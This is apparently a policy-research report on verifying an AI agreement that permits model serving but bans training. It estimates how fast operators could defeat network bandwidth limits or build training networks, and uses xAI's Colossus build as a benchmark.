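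A smaller model such as Llama, with a training state of about 6.5 terabytes, would fit into one rack with 13.5 terabytes of fast memory. The bandwidth cap is also almost ten times the 13.1 MB/s that Scher and Thiergart calculated for low-communication training. Lucid Computing leaves models of this size out of its estimates but claims that the cap and router would keep racks from training one together efficiently. That claim is hard to reconcile with Scher and Thiergart's figure. Every rack in such a run also needs the same update, so it matters much less which rack a message reaches.

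Sarbakysh and Moskvin's cap of 1 MB/s applies to a server with only two GPUs, which works out to 500 KB/s per GPU. The caps are about 1 KB/s per GPU for Scher and Thiergart and 1.7 MB/s per GPU for Lucid Computing. A cap limits little unless the agreement also fixes the size of the pod.

### Loading a model through the limit

Before a pod can answer requests, it needs the model's parameters, which must normally cross the same boundary as the requests. At 125 KB/s, the 812 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days to arrive. At 1 MB/s they would take more than nine days, and in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, loading even a much smaller model broke the limit. Under Lucid Computing's cap, Llama would load in under two hours, and a model with 6 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would load in a little over 13 hours. These shorter times may be why the company specifies no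 exception for loading. A 13-hour wait is tolerable when a new model is released, but not after every crash.

The tighter designs need an exception, and Scher and Thiergart propose letting a pod use the high setting occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s Llama would load in about 16 seconds, so this window could be very short, and its length matters more than the cap. An hour at the high setting could carry 180 terabytes, over 8,000 times as much as the low setting passes in two days. A violator could train at nearly full speed for that hour every two days, which would slow the run about 48-fold instead of 100-fold. One minute would carry only 3 terabytes, enough for a few exchanges of gradients. The next window would then be two days away, time enough for almost 28,000 of Llama's training steps, which is more than fifty times the 500 steps between exchanges in the DiLoCo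 runs that Scher and Thiergart cite.

Among the other options Sarbakysh and Moskvin list, the verifier could judge total traffic over a longer period or permit rare bursts. A stricter option they list is to place the model on a server that the verifier trusts, check there that it is permitted, and only then forward it to the pod. This would prevent an operator from passing off gradients as a model, but the operator would have to trust that server with its most valuable file.

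They also point out that loading a model requires only inward traffic, whereas training needs traffic both ways. A limiter could therefore open only the inward path. A pod could receive a new model in seconds, but its gradients would still leave at 125 KB/s, and a pod that cannot send its gradients contributes nothing to a shared run. Scher and Thiergart already suggest separate limits for input and output, so this would be a small change to their design.

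Storage inside the pod would reduce how often models have to be loaded over the network. NVIDIA's trays each have four drives, which typically serve as a fast local cache. A rack that kept its model on these drives could restart after a fault without reloading it over the network, so only a new model would need the exception. Lucid Computing is wary of local storage because it lets a rack hold a larger part of an oversized model during training. It recommends that operators declare the drives and inspectors check them.

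### Undoing the limits

No one has published a timed reversal, so the table's estimates are simple arithmetic for a fleet of 16,384 GPUs, which would fill 228 racks of 72 or 128 pods of 128. They assume twenty technicians are at work around the clock and need one minute per cable and half an hour per tray. The last column adds the one to three days that a fleet with an intact training network needs.

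| Form of the limit | What the operator does | Time for the reversal | Time until a large run works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alarm or cap | Changes a setting or falsifies the reports | Minutes | 1–3 days |
| Physical switch | Flips 128 switches | Minutes to 2 hours | 1–3 days |
| Cables unplugged and kept on site | Replugs 4,104 cables to start, 32,832 in all | 3.5 hours to start, 27 hours in all | 1–4 days |
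| Network adapters removed and kept on site | Refits 8,208 boards in 4,104 trays, then replugs the cables | 4–5 days | 5–8 days |
| Equipment destroyed or sent away | Buys replacements | Depends on delivery | Weeks or months |

If the limit is software on the operator's own servers, the operator has almost nothing to undo, because it can keep the reporting program running and feed it false numbers. A limiter that both parties control is harder to defeat this way. Lucid Computing suggests that the two parties design the devices together, and that two could sit on the same connection, one made by each side. The operator could not change the settings alone, but it could run a cable around the devices. If the old training switches were still in the building, it could also reconnect the racks to those, bypassing the limiters and the random router.

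One person walking from pod to pod could flip the 128 physical switches in about two hours. The exception for model loading makes this reversal easier because the fast connections are used from time to time to load a new model. The operator therefore knows that most of them work and should find fewer faults when testing them for training. The exception also provides some cover, since a switch in the high position looks like a scheduled load until it is due to be switched back.

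The estimate for cables depends on how many a training run needs. NVIDIA's parts list includes 72 training adapters per rack and, at the switch end, 72 transceivers with two 400 Gb/s ports each. That makes 144 cables per rack if every port has its own fiber. An operator in a hurry could begin with one cable per tray, or 18 per rack, and let the tray's other GPUs send their data through the connected adapter. Those 18 cables would carry 900 GB/s. Newer chips finish each training step sooner than Llama's did and so need more than 131 GB/s, but probably not seven times as much. Technicians could plug in the other cables after training had started. One minute per cable is realistic only if someone labeled both ends before unplugging them and kept the connectors clean. An operator that expected to cheat would do both, and one that only wanted to resume training someday would have the same reason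 to.

Removing the adapters delays the operator longer because they sit on two boards inside each tray. To reinstall them, a technician has to pull each tray out of the rack, open it, fit the boards and put it back. The rack cannot serve users in the meantime, and some trays will probably fail afterwards. Even so, the work takes only days if the boards are stored on site. If the agreement required the operator to destroy or export the boards, the fleet would be in much the same position as one that never had a training network.

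Unless equipment leaves the site, these limits add at most about five days to the conversion, and the ones that are cheapest to introduce add only hours or nothing. Except for limits set in software, their main effect is that a violator has to have someone flip a switch or move a cable where a camera or an inspector might see it.

### The ease of withdrawal

Scher and Thiergart value the flexibility of their design, partly because the parties can adjust the limits as training methods change. They concede that this flexibility also lets a government leave the agreement quickly. They compare this to the United States' withdrawal from the JCPOA, the 2015 agreement that restricted Iran's nuclear program, and say that a change in domestic priorities could easily end an AI agreement too. They write that limits meant to last for decades would need a more permanent basis than networking equipment.

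They reply that many ways of verifying an agreement, not only network limits, would struggle against years of open defiance. For example, if governments required chips with built-in mechanisms that restrict or report their use, a country that rejected the agreement could build its own chips without those mechanisms.

The reply is correct about the long run but ignores the difference in speed. Designing a chip and producing it in quantity takes years, which other governments could use to negotiate or prepare a response, while replugging cables takes only a day or two. If a government withdraws openly, the others know at once, and the short conversion time matters only because it leaves them little time to react. A secret violation is worse for them because the same few days may pass before they learn of it.

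The parties could gain more time by removing the network boards and storing them in another country. But they would then lose much of the flexibility that Scher and Thiergart value, because even an operator with permission to train would have to wait for the boards.

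## A serving fleet with no training network

A fleet that never had a training network is missing much more than adapter boards, because only an ordinary data-center network connects its racks. According to *Market Guide for Data Center Switching* (Lerner and Aragon, 2026), most organizations run models that others have trained and plan their hardware accordingly. Few of them own enough accelerators to train a large model. An agreement that allowed serving and banned training could change that by giving companies a reason to build very large fleets without training networks.

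Lerner and Aragon advise against reusing existing switches for AI. Training traffic comes in sudden bursts and is very sensitive to data dropped by switches, and ordinary networks often handle both problems poorly. The operator therefore has to build a second network, with a fast network port for every accelerator, switches, transceivers, cables, trays to carry the fiber, and racks, power and cooling for the switches. Technicians then have to test every link.

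A fleet of 32,768 accelerators, twice as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1, would fill 456 racks at 72 per rack. In this example, each accelerator has one network port.

### Counting switches and links

A Clos network is non-blocking if all the accelerators can send at full speed at the same time, whichever partners they send to. Every switch below the top layer must then have as many links going up as coming down. With 64-port switches, each switch in the bottom layer serves 32 accelerators, so the fleet needs 1,024 of them. The middle layer receives 32,768 links from below and sends the same number upward, so it needs another 1,024. Top-layer switches have nothing above them and can use all 64 ports for links from below, so 512 are enough. For N accelerators and switches with k ports,

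2N/k + 2N/k + N/k = 5N/k = 2,560 switches.

The network has N links between the accelerators and the bottom layer, N between the bottom and middle layers, and N between the middle and top layers, for a total of 3N = 98,304 links. A fiber link needs a transceiver at each end, so the network needs up to 196,608 transceivers. Using copper cables for the shortest links would reduce that number.

A network needs fewer layers if its switches have more ports. *Understanding Lifecycle Management Complexity of Datacenter Topologies* (Zhang, Niranjan Mysore and colleagues, 2019) gives the number of layers for N accelerators and k-port switches as the logarithm of N/2 to the base k/2. For 32,768 accelerators and 64-port switches this is 2.8, so the network needs three layers. With 512-port switches it is 1.75, so two layers are enough, and the fleet needs only 3N/k = 192 switches and 2N = 65,536 links.

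Switches with 512 ports have only recently become possible. TechRepublic's *AI Data Centers Face a Networking Bottleneck as GPU Clusters Grow* (2026) gives the capacity of Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switch chip as 102.4 terabits per second, enough for 512 ports at 200 gigabits per second each. A switch built on it might have 64 sockets of 1.6 Tb/s, and splitter cables would divide each socket into eight links. Switches with 1.6 Tb/s sockets only reached customers as samples in the second quarter of 2026, according to Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks*, and the market analysts at Dell'Oro expected volumes to grow in the second half of the year.

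An operator in a hurry could do almost as well with switches already in mass production. If technicians split each port of a 64-port, 800 Gb/s switch into four, it becomes a 256-port switch at 200 Gb/s. Two layers of these, 384 switches in all, can connect 32,768 accelerators. This design also needs far fewer transceivers, because one transceiver at the switch serves four links. The switches need 24,576 and the accelerators 32,768, for a total of 57,344 instead of 196,608.

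In exchange, each accelerator gets 200 Gb/s instead of 800. The reduction matters little for exchanging gradients. Even on the more cautious estimate for Llama, that took about 32 Gb/s per GPU, so 200 Gb/s leaves a wide margin for newer chips.

### Finding room in a working building

The 2,560 switches in the three-layer network would draw 5.1 megawatts if each drew 2 kW (an assumed figure). Hasnie's *AI-Era Cloud Network Transformation* puts the draw of a rack full of 800 Gb/s switches, with their transceivers, at over 10 kW. At 10 kW per rack, the switches would fill 512 racks, more than the accelerators do. Even at 30 kW per rack, they would fill 171. The version with 384 switches would need about 0.8 megawatts and 77 racks at 10 kW each.

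A building full of serving racks may not have 5 megawatts to spare. The operator could free that much power for the switches by turning off about 40 accelerator racks, assuming each draws 130 kW. The cooling is harder to reuse, because the accelerator racks rely mainly on liquid while most switches with plug-in transceivers rely on air. Hasnie warns that adding liquid cooling to a building designed for air costs much more than including it from the start. The compact network mostly avoids this problem because it draws only about as much power as six accelerator racks.

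Fiber also takes up space. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a cable tray could hold a few thousand fibers at most. In the three-layer network, each of the 32,768 links to the top layer needs at least two fibers, one for each direction, so at least 65,536 fibers run to the area where the top-layer switches stand. At 3,000 fibers per tray, they fill 22 trays. Some transceivers use eight fibers per link, which would raise the number of trays to almost 90.

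The trays will exist only if the building's designers planned far enough ahead. Mogul and Wilkes, who work at Google, write in *Physical Deployability Matters* (2023) that Google's engineers seldom remove old cables when they add new ones, since someone might pull out the wrong cable or damage its neighbors. They therefore leave enough tray space for several generations. A building intended only for serving may have no such reserve, and installers would then have to hang trays above racks that are still in service.

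Copper cables are cheaper than fiber over short distances but get thicker as speeds rise. Mogul and Wilkes cite Amazon's 2.5-meter cables, which were 6.7 millimeters thick at 100 Gb/s and 11 millimeters thick at 400 Gb/s. Amazon had up to 256 of them in one rack of switches and changed to a thinner type with built-in electronics.

The accelerators may also lack suitable network cards. NVIDIA's current racks include them, but an operator who never planned to train could have bought servers without them. At half an hour per tray of four accelerators, fitting cards to 8,192 trays takes 4,096 hours of work, or about two days for 200 people working ten hours a day. Fitting the cards is the only physical work that takes accelerators out of service, and a crew can do it a few racks at a time.

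### From links to working days

Connecting a link involves laying the cable, plugging in both ends and checking that it works. Suppose this takes ten minutes. Connecting the 98,304 links of the three-layer network would then take 16,384 hours of work, or about 8 days for 200 people working ten hours a day and 33 days for 50 people.

The ten minutes per link is an assumption, and published measurements are hard to find. Google tracks hours of effort and "first-pass yield", the share of switches and links that work without repair, but Mogul and Wilkes give no values for either. They say that an extra five minutes on each of 10,000 items would add about a week. That is 833 hours of work, which implies a crew of about 21 people working 40-hour weeks. At ten minutes per link, a crew of that size would take almost 20 weeks to connect 98,304 links. Mogul and Wilkes were illustrating how small delays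 add up and may not have had a real crew in mind, but their arithmetic suggests that 200 installers in one building would be unusual.

A crew can also be too large. Mogul and Wilkes point out that only so many people can work on one rack. The compact network has 77 switch racks, so at two people per rack, 154 can work on the switches at once. Three quarters of the network's link ends are at switches, so if plugging in takes most of the time, a crew much larger than 200 would leave people waiting.

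Prebuilt bundles would save more time than extra workers. A bundle is a set of equal-length fibers joined at the factory, so installers can lay many links at once. Zhang and colleagues report that bundles cut the cost of cabling Google's Jupiter network by about 40 percent, and Mogul and Wilkes report that bundles also avoided weeks of delay. Neither figure is a time per link. Suppose a bundle of 32 links takes about an hour to lay, and plugging in each end of a link then takes a minute. Each link would take about four minutes instead of ten, so the three-layer network would take 6,554 hours of labor, or a little over 3 days for 200 people and 13 days for 50.

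The factory has to know the length of every bundle, which depends on where the racks stand. If the operator changes the floor plan after ordering, some bundles may be too short. The regular pattern of a Clos network makes the order much simpler. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a Clos network for 131,072 servers needs 74 types of bundle, while a network with randomly chosen connections needs 1,577.

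Installers also make mistakes. *RNG* (Bernardi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that installers connected fewer than 1.5 percent of links wrongly when Amazon built two networks with partly random wiring. Those networks carry general traffic, not AI training. A Clos network's visible pattern should make errors rarer, though a crew rushing in an unfamiliar building could make more. Assuming that 1.5 percent of links in the three-layer network are wrong and another 2 percent fail because of dirty connectors or defective transceivers, technicians would have about 3,440 links to fix, including about 1,475 wrong ones. At half an hour per link, that would take 200 people slightly less than a day and 50 people three and a half days.

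Software can find the faults quickly if it checks each connection against the plan as soon as installers make it. Hasnie claims that such checks have cut deployment time by up to 90 percent for early adopters, but doesn't name any. A saving that large is hard to believe for deployment as a whole, which consists mainly of handling cable, but it is more plausible for the last stage, when people would otherwise trace faulty links one by one.

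### Waiting for switches and transceivers

An operator without the parts would spend far longer waiting for them than installing them. Gartner analysts Lerner and Aragon expected buyers of general-purpose data-center switches to wait three to nine months through mid-2027, up from one to two months in mid-2025. *IT infrastructure shortages are real and lasting* (Desmond, 2026) quotes another analyst who found that companies used to waiting 30 to 45 days for various kinds of equipment now wait 6, 12 or even 18 months. The main cause is a shortage of memory chips, which switches need and makers of AI servers buy in large numbers. *Networking demand remains resilient, but component shortages threaten shipment schedules* (Jing, 2026) also lists circuit boards and simple electronic components as scarce.

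These figures describe ordinary corporate buyers. Lerner and Aragon write that manufacturers are shifting their effort toward AI networks and their largest customers, so a big cloud company ordering training switches should wait less than a bank replacing its office network. Manufacturers also have to wait for parts. Converge Digest reported that the chief executive of Arista Networks said on an earnings call in late 2025 that the wait for its components was 38 to 52 weeks. *Arista hits first $3B quarter as AI networking demand continues* (Cooney, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Arista was seeing "significant improvements" after it signed multiyear agreements with suppliers.

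Optical parts seem to be scarcer. EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026) cites a white paper by RETN, a network operator, which found that typical delivery times had grown from about three months to between 12 and 15, with some orders taking 18 months or longer. RETN runs long-distance networks, so much of its equipment differs from the transceivers inside a data center, but both need some of the same components. According to IT之家's *AI热潮推高光网络设备价格，有运营商等交付最久得等一年半* (2026), RETN complains that network operators now have to outbid AI data centers for chips. RETN also concedes that some operators worsened their own position by postponing upgrades.

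At an optics fair in Shenzhen in September 2026, exhibitors told the reporter 李 (2026), in *直击光博会*, that customers had already booked their capacity for some products into 2027. Fiber and connectors were also in short supply. Antipov (2026), in *GPU ещё можно заказать. Оптику для дата-центров уже расписали до 2029 года*, reports that customers have reserved data-center optics as far ahead as 2029. Customers with reservations will receive parts throughout the booked period, so the length of an order book is not a delivery time. A full order book mainly hurts buyers who have reserved nothing.

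A proposed US ban on new Chinese transceivers could further delay American operators. Li (2026), in *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out*, warns that the ban could take effect before Western factories can make enough replacements, leaving some GPUs without a network.

None of these sources gives the delivery time for a large order of training switches and data-center transceivers. A reasonable estimate is three to twelve months, with favored customers near the lower end and the transceivers usually arriving last. An operator can shorten the wait by accepting substitutes. Mogul and Wilkes call this fungibility and say operators value it because it reduces the effect of a shortage at one supplier. Substitution is easier with Ethernet than with InfiniBand, which does not have several makers of compatible equipment.

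The delays also depend on the AI boom. If an agreement stopped the construction of new training clusters, demand for their switches and transceivers would fall and the queues might soon disappear. In mid-2025 a buyer could get ordinary switches in a month or two. A verifier should therefore not rely on 2026 delivery times to protect the agreement.

### Parts already in a warehouse

An operator who already has all the parts doesn't have to wait for them. They needn't take up much room. A transceiver is about as long as a finger, and roughly ten shipping containers could probably hold the three-layer network's 196,608 transceivers and 2,560 boxed switches. One or two would be enough for the compact version.

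Such a stock could come from former training clusters, which might leave large amounts of used equipment behind after an agreement. The owner of a serving fleet could buy or keep some of it. A cloud company could also divert deliveries from a legal project or take switches out of other buildings, which is easiest where the equipment is interchangeable. Mogul and Wilkes mention that Meta uses the same switch chassis in every layer of its data-center network, so a switch from one place can replace a switch in another.

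Every operator needs spares, so the quantity of network parts in storage is more telling than their presence. Spares for a few percent of the links are ordinary, but a complete set of switches for a network that doesn't exist is hard to explain. Prebuilt fiber bundles would be even harder to explain, because their lengths match the distances between particular racks. An inspector who found 74 kinds of bundle cut to fit a serving hall would have good reason to ask what they were for.

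Long before any violation, the owner could also openly install part of the network. Lightwave notes that existing fiber trunks can remain useful when switches become faster. A serving fleet might have spare trunks for future growth or for moving caches between racks. With trunks, trays and power in place, the operator would need to add only the switches, transceivers and short cables at the ends. Google's engineers rearrange existing fiber between switches, which takes less work than installing new fiber.

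### What suppliers could notice

An order for parts may be the earliest sign of this kind of conversion, since it can come months before any work in the building. Few companies would handle such an order. According to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026), NVIDIA and the Canadian manufacturer Celestica together had almost half of Ethernet switch sales in AI clusters. A verifier who could examine the sales records of those two and a handful of others would see most sales of switches suitable for a large training network. The important chips in transceivers also come from few companies. An exhibitor in Shenzhen told 李 that Broadcom and Marvell were especially strong in the signal-processing chips that many fast transceivers contain.

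But a single order would hardly show in market totals. IDC (2026) put NVIDIA's Ethernet switch revenue in the first quarter of 2026 at $2.1 billion, or 21.5 percent of the data-center segment, which makes the whole segment worth about $9.8 billion. At an assumed $50,000 each, 2,560 switches would cost $128 million, or 1.3 percent of the segment's quarterly revenue, and 384 would cost about $19 million, or 0.2 percent. The seller would know about the order, but its records might show only that a large customer bought equipment, not which building it was for.

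At present such orders are also routine. Dell'Oro Group found that in the second quarter of 2026, sales of switches for AI back-end networks passed those for ordinary front-end networks for the first time. An agreement that banned large training runs would eliminate some of these orders and make the rest stand out more. Many of the rest would still be legal, because operators also use fast back-end networks to serve the largest models. To tell legal orders from illegal ones, a verifier would need the delivery address and a description of the network the buyer intended to build, and could then compare that description with the building.

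The operator can get around this by splitting the purchase among resellers or ordering before the agreement takes effect. A government planning to cheat could rely on domestic manufacturers whose records foreign inspectors can't see. China makes a large share of the world's transceivers, though 李's informants said its industry still needed to strengthen some of the key chips. Some newer transceivers omit much of the signal processing, which would weaken a check based on sales of signal-processing chips.

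Purchasing records would therefore be most useful for detecting a conversion by a private company that has no networking equipment and must buy the whole network at once, and they are much less useful when the operator already has equipment in storage.

### Which step sets the total

Bernardi and colleagues describe how Amazon usually fits out a new data center. Crews install power, cooling, patch panels and the trunk cables between rooms before the server racks arrive, then connect the racks. Cabling after the racks arrive is "riskier and slower", and almost all the cabling in a retrofit happens at that stage.

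Most steps can still overlap. While the switches are on order, electricians can prepare power and cooling, other crews can hang trays and lay fiber, and engineers can test the training software on a small cluster. Technicians can mount and connect the switches as they arrive. The table gives estimated times for the three-layer network with 200 people, assuming that two people take one hour to mount a switch.

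| Step | Operator who orders parts | Operator with parts in stock |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain parts | 3–12 months, sometimes 18 | A few days |
| Prepare power, cooling, racks and trays | During the wait | 1–4 weeks, or finished in advance |
| Fit network cards, if missing | 2 days | 2 days |
| Mount 2,560 switches | 3 days | 3 days |
| Connect 98,304 links | 3–8 days | 3–8 days |
| Test links and repair faults | 3–7 days | 3–7 days |
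| Start and scale up training | 1–3 days | 1–3 days |
| Total, with overlaps | 3–13 months | 10–20 days, or up to 7 weeks if the building is not ready |

If the operator has to order parts, the slowest delivery determines the total time, because everything after it adds only two or three weeks. A missing transceiver can delay the work as much as a missing switch. An operator that already has the parts is limited by the building's power and cooling if they aren't ready, and otherwise by cabling and link tests. The lower end of that range would be shorter than even the 19 days xAI took for Colossus, although xAI also had to install the accelerators.

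With a smaller crew, labor would determine the total time for any operator who had the parts, because fifty people laying single cables need 33 days for the links alone. Hiring and clearing another 150 technicians at short notice could be difficult, particularly if the operator wanted few people to know about the project.

### A smaller or slower network

All of these estimates fall if the operator accepts less bandwidth. The most effective change is to give each tray one 400 Gb/s port instead of four, the same shortcut as for a fleet with unplugged cables. Each rack still has 900 GB/s. If technicians split each 800 Gb/s port of a 64-port switch in two, two layers of these switches can join exactly 8,192 trays.

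| Network | Accelerators | Speed per accelerator | Switches | Transceivers | Links | Days for 50 people, single cables | Days for 50 people, bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers of 64 ports | 32,768 | 800 Gb/s | 2,560 | 196,608 | 98,304 | 33 | 13 |
| Two layers of 256 ports | 32,768 | 200 Gb/s | 384 | 57,344 | 65,536 | 22 | 9 |
| Two layers of 512 ports | 32,768 | 200 Gb/s | 192 | 45,056 | 65,536 | 22 | 9 |
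| Two layers of 128 ports, one port per tray | 32,768 | 100 Gb/s | 192 | 20,480 | 16,384 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Two layers of 64 ports | 2,048 | 800 Gb/s | 96 | 8,192 | 4,096 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

The transceiver counts assume fiber on every link and one transceiver for all the links that share a split port. With one port per tray, the operator needs about a tenth as many transceivers and a sixth as many links as the full network. Fifty people could connect this smaller network in less than a week, even without bundles. The upper layer could have even less capacity, since Meta gave the top layer of its Llama network only a seventh of full capacity.

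Connecting fewer accelerators also shortens the work but makes the training run longer. Two layers of ordinary 64-port switches can connect 2,048 accelerators, and a small crew could cable those in a day or two. But if they were the same chips as Meta's, they would need about 430 days to do what 16,384 of Meta's GPUs did in 54, which would give observers much longer to find them. An operator could start training on a small group and connect the rest in stages during the run, so that the first weeks of training overlapped with the last weeks of cabling.

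Purchases are also a weaker sign of a conversion when the network is modest. An operator that owns 10,000 switches and keeps spares for 2 percent of them has 200 in storage, enough to build the one-port-per-tray network without buying any. It might still have to order some of the 20,480 transceivers, but a company that runs several large data centers could take many of those from its spares too.

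## xAI's Colossus: 19 days from first rack to training

In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI turned a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into Colossus, a training cluster of 100,000 GPUs. It is the fastest well-documented build of this size, so it is a useful check on the estimate of 10 to 20 days for an operator who has all the parts for a training network in stock. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips and the network, announced that the facility and cluster took 122 days to build and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Both xAI and NVIDIA had reasons to want the project to look fast, and the 19-day figure probably covers only about a third of the chips.

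### When the clock started and stopped

NVIDIA gave no dates, but Musk's posts supply most of them. On July 22, 2024, he wrote that training had started at about 4:20 that morning (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk fires up the most powerful AI training cluster*, 2024). The first rack would have arrived 19 days earlier, on about July 3. On September 2 he wrote that the team had brought the 100,000-chip cluster online over the weekend, 122 days "from start to finish" (Hetzner, *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*, 2024). That puts the start of the project in early May, and xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* also dates the groundbreaking to May. So crews had about two months to prepare the building before the first rack arrived, and training began about six weeks before the 122 days were up.

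The number of chips that took part on July 22 is less certain. Data Center Dynamics' *xAI's Memphis Supercluster has gone live* cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that xAI had around 32,000 GPUs then and would bring the rest online by the fourth quarter. The article also doubted that training had started, because debugging a new cluster takes time.

The power supply makes the lower number believable. Officials at the local utility expected Colossus to draw up to 150 megawatts, or about 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and other equipment. In July the grid connection delivered 8 megawatts, enough for about 5,300 GPUs. Even 32,000 GPUs would have needed about 48 megawatts, most of it from on-site generators.

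In late September, about twelve weeks after the first rack, Semafor's *Elon Musk's new Memphis data center hits an AI milestone* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that xAI had just got all 100,000 chips running at the same time. They may not have been running a single job, however. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps notes on large clusters, mentions rumors that the four halls holding the chips were not designed to work as one system. NVIDIA's announcement a month later described excellent network performance "across all three tiers" while xAI's model, Grok, was training, which suggests a very large job but doesn't give its size. Neither company has published when one job first used every chip.

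A conversion is complete once a large training run is working, so the comparable figure for Colossus is between 19 days and twelve weeks. Nineteen days is fair if the first job used all 32,000 chips, but the true figure is longer if that job was a trial on a few thousand.

The pace also dropped after the first three weeks, from about 1,700 GPUs a day (32,000 in 19 days) to about 1,100 a day (the other 68,000 in about nine weeks). xAI reports that it later added another 100,000 in 92 days, also about 1,100 a day. Lack of power probably explains part of the slowdown. TechRadar's *xAI cluster is now the most powerful AI training system* quotes a report that the site's 14 generators could not supply all 100,000 GPUs, and Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* concludes that power, rather than computing equipment or networking, held the project back.

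### What xAI had ready

Much of the speed came from work and purchases not counted in the 19 days. Buntz (2025) reports in *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI 'Colossus'* that xAI rejected quotes of 18 to 24 months for new construction, took over the empty factory, and leased generators and a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States. xAI also took chips that NVIDIA had already delivered to Tesla, another of Musk's companies (Hetzner), which few operators could do.

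*Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build* (Kennedy, 2024) describes the racks, which were standard units, after a tour that the server maker Supermicro sponsored and Musk's team approved. Each Supermicro rack holds eight servers, with 64 GPUs in total, and its own pump unit for liquid cooling. Eight racks form a group of 512 GPUs. Dell supplied about half of the racks, by Lockwood's account. It is not public how much of the assembly took place at the factory, but since the racks were rolled onto the floor, they presumably arrived with most of their servers installed. For 32,000 GPUs, xAI would have received 500 racks in 19 days, or about 26 a day.

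Nobody has published the size of the workforce either. Kennedy, who visited during and after construction, credits a "surge of experts" and says that anyone who saw only the finished halls would have had a different idea of how many people the build took.

### Seventy-two cables per rack

Colossus has the same kind of three-layer network as the largest example in the previous section. Each server has nine 400 Gb/s links. Eight go to the training network, one per GPU, and the ninth connects the CPUs to a separate network with its own switches. With eight servers per rack, that makes 72 cables leaving every rack, not counting the slower management cables.

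A factory can't finish connecting those cables. Lockwood notes that the switches stand in their own racks and infers that the wiring is "rail-optimized", meaning that the first GPU of every server in a group connects to one switch, the second GPU to another, and so on. Each server then has cables running to eight different switches some distance away. The sizes of the switches and server groups are consistent with this layout. NVIDIA's SN5600 switch has 64 ports of 800 Gb/s, which can each be split into two of 400 Gb/s, so eight switches can serve a group of 64 servers with half of their ports and use the other half to connect to the next layer of switches.

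At full speed in every layer, 32,000 GPUs would need 96,000 links, or 64,000 if the links between switches ran at 800 Gb/s. At the ten minutes per link assumed earlier, 56 to 84 people working ten hours a day could connect them in 19 days. That crew is large but not extraordinary, so the 19 days are consistent with the assumption, but they support it only weakly because installers could have laid much of the fiber in May and June. Kennedy says that every run was cut to length and labeled, and he met some of the people doing the work in August, when the cluster had supposedly been training for weeks.

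Testing seems to have been messy. Buntz reports, from xAI's account at the launch of Grok 3, that the team found servers with mismatched versions of the BIOS (the software that starts a server), and that engineers unplugged cables to see whether the cluster became stable, then rerouted connections as needed. It is hard to tell how long this took because chips and power were still arriving throughout. A serving fleet bought in several batches could have the same firmware problem, and its operator might not discover it until first trying to train across servers from different batches.

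NVIDIA also claims that its network hardware kept data moving at 95 percent of capacity, against 60 percent for standard Ethernet at this scale. An operator in a hurry could accept 60 percent, because exchanging gradients needs much less than that. However, collisions that delay a few GPUs would still hold up the others.

### Faster than what?

Most comparisons with ordinary builds don't measure how long it takes to install a network. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed after SpaceX acquired xAI, compares the 122 days with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on an undeveloped site. Most of those two years go into land, buildings and power, which a serving fleet already has.

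NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a closer comparison. TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang calls Tesla and SpaceX boss Elon Musk 'superhuman'* quotes him as saying that a supercomputer normally takes three years to plan and, once the equipment arrives, another year to get working. That final year covers the same work as xAI's 19 days or twelve weeks. Huang was praising a very large customer and offered no examples, so the year is best read as a rough impression.

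xAI's second site shows how much depends on where the count begins. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, date its start to March 7, 2025, when xAI bought a warehouse in Memphis. By August 22 they could count 119 chillers there, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of equipment, and they write that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months to get as far. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* turned this into 200 megawatts "up and running", but chillers are not GPUs, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues themselves warn of a lag between a working data center and working chips.

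SpaceX says the first cluster at this second site took 91 days. If that count started at the purchase, it ended on June 6. But on June 17, Musk was still planning to bring the site's 110,000 chips online "soon", according to The Daily Memphian's *Elon Musk talks xAI in Memphis and beyond*. Either the count started well after the purchase or the first cluster was small. Anintent's *Anthropic SpaceX Colossus compute deal*, a less reliable source that relies on trade reporting, says the site came online in January 2026, ten months after the purchase.

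| Project | Counted from | Counted to | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, perhaps 32,000 GPUs | First rack | First training | 19 days | NVIDIA |
| Colossus, 100,000 GPUs | First rack | All chips running at once | About 12 weeks | Dates from Tom's Hardware and Semafor |
| Colossus, 100,000 GPUs | Start of work in the factory | Cluster declared online | 122 days | xAI |
| Colossus, second 100,000 GPUs | Unstated | Doubled | 92 days | xAI |
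| Colossus 2, first cluster | Unstated | Online | 91 days | SpaceX |
| Colossus 2 | Purchase of the warehouse | 200 MW of cooling | 5.5 months | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Colossus 2 | Purchase of the warehouse | Online | 10 months | Anintent |
| Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI | Unstated | Stage comparable to 200 MW of cooling | 15 months | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Typical supercomputer | Delivery of equipment | Everything working | 1 year | Huang, in TweakTown |

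How long the doubling of Colossus took is also unclear. xAI's page lists 276 days from groundbreaking to 200,000 GPUs, but the 122 days for the initial build and the 92 for the doubling add up to only 214. NVIDIA described the doubling as under way in October 2024, and xAI dates its completion to February 2025, so the work probably took longer than 92 days.

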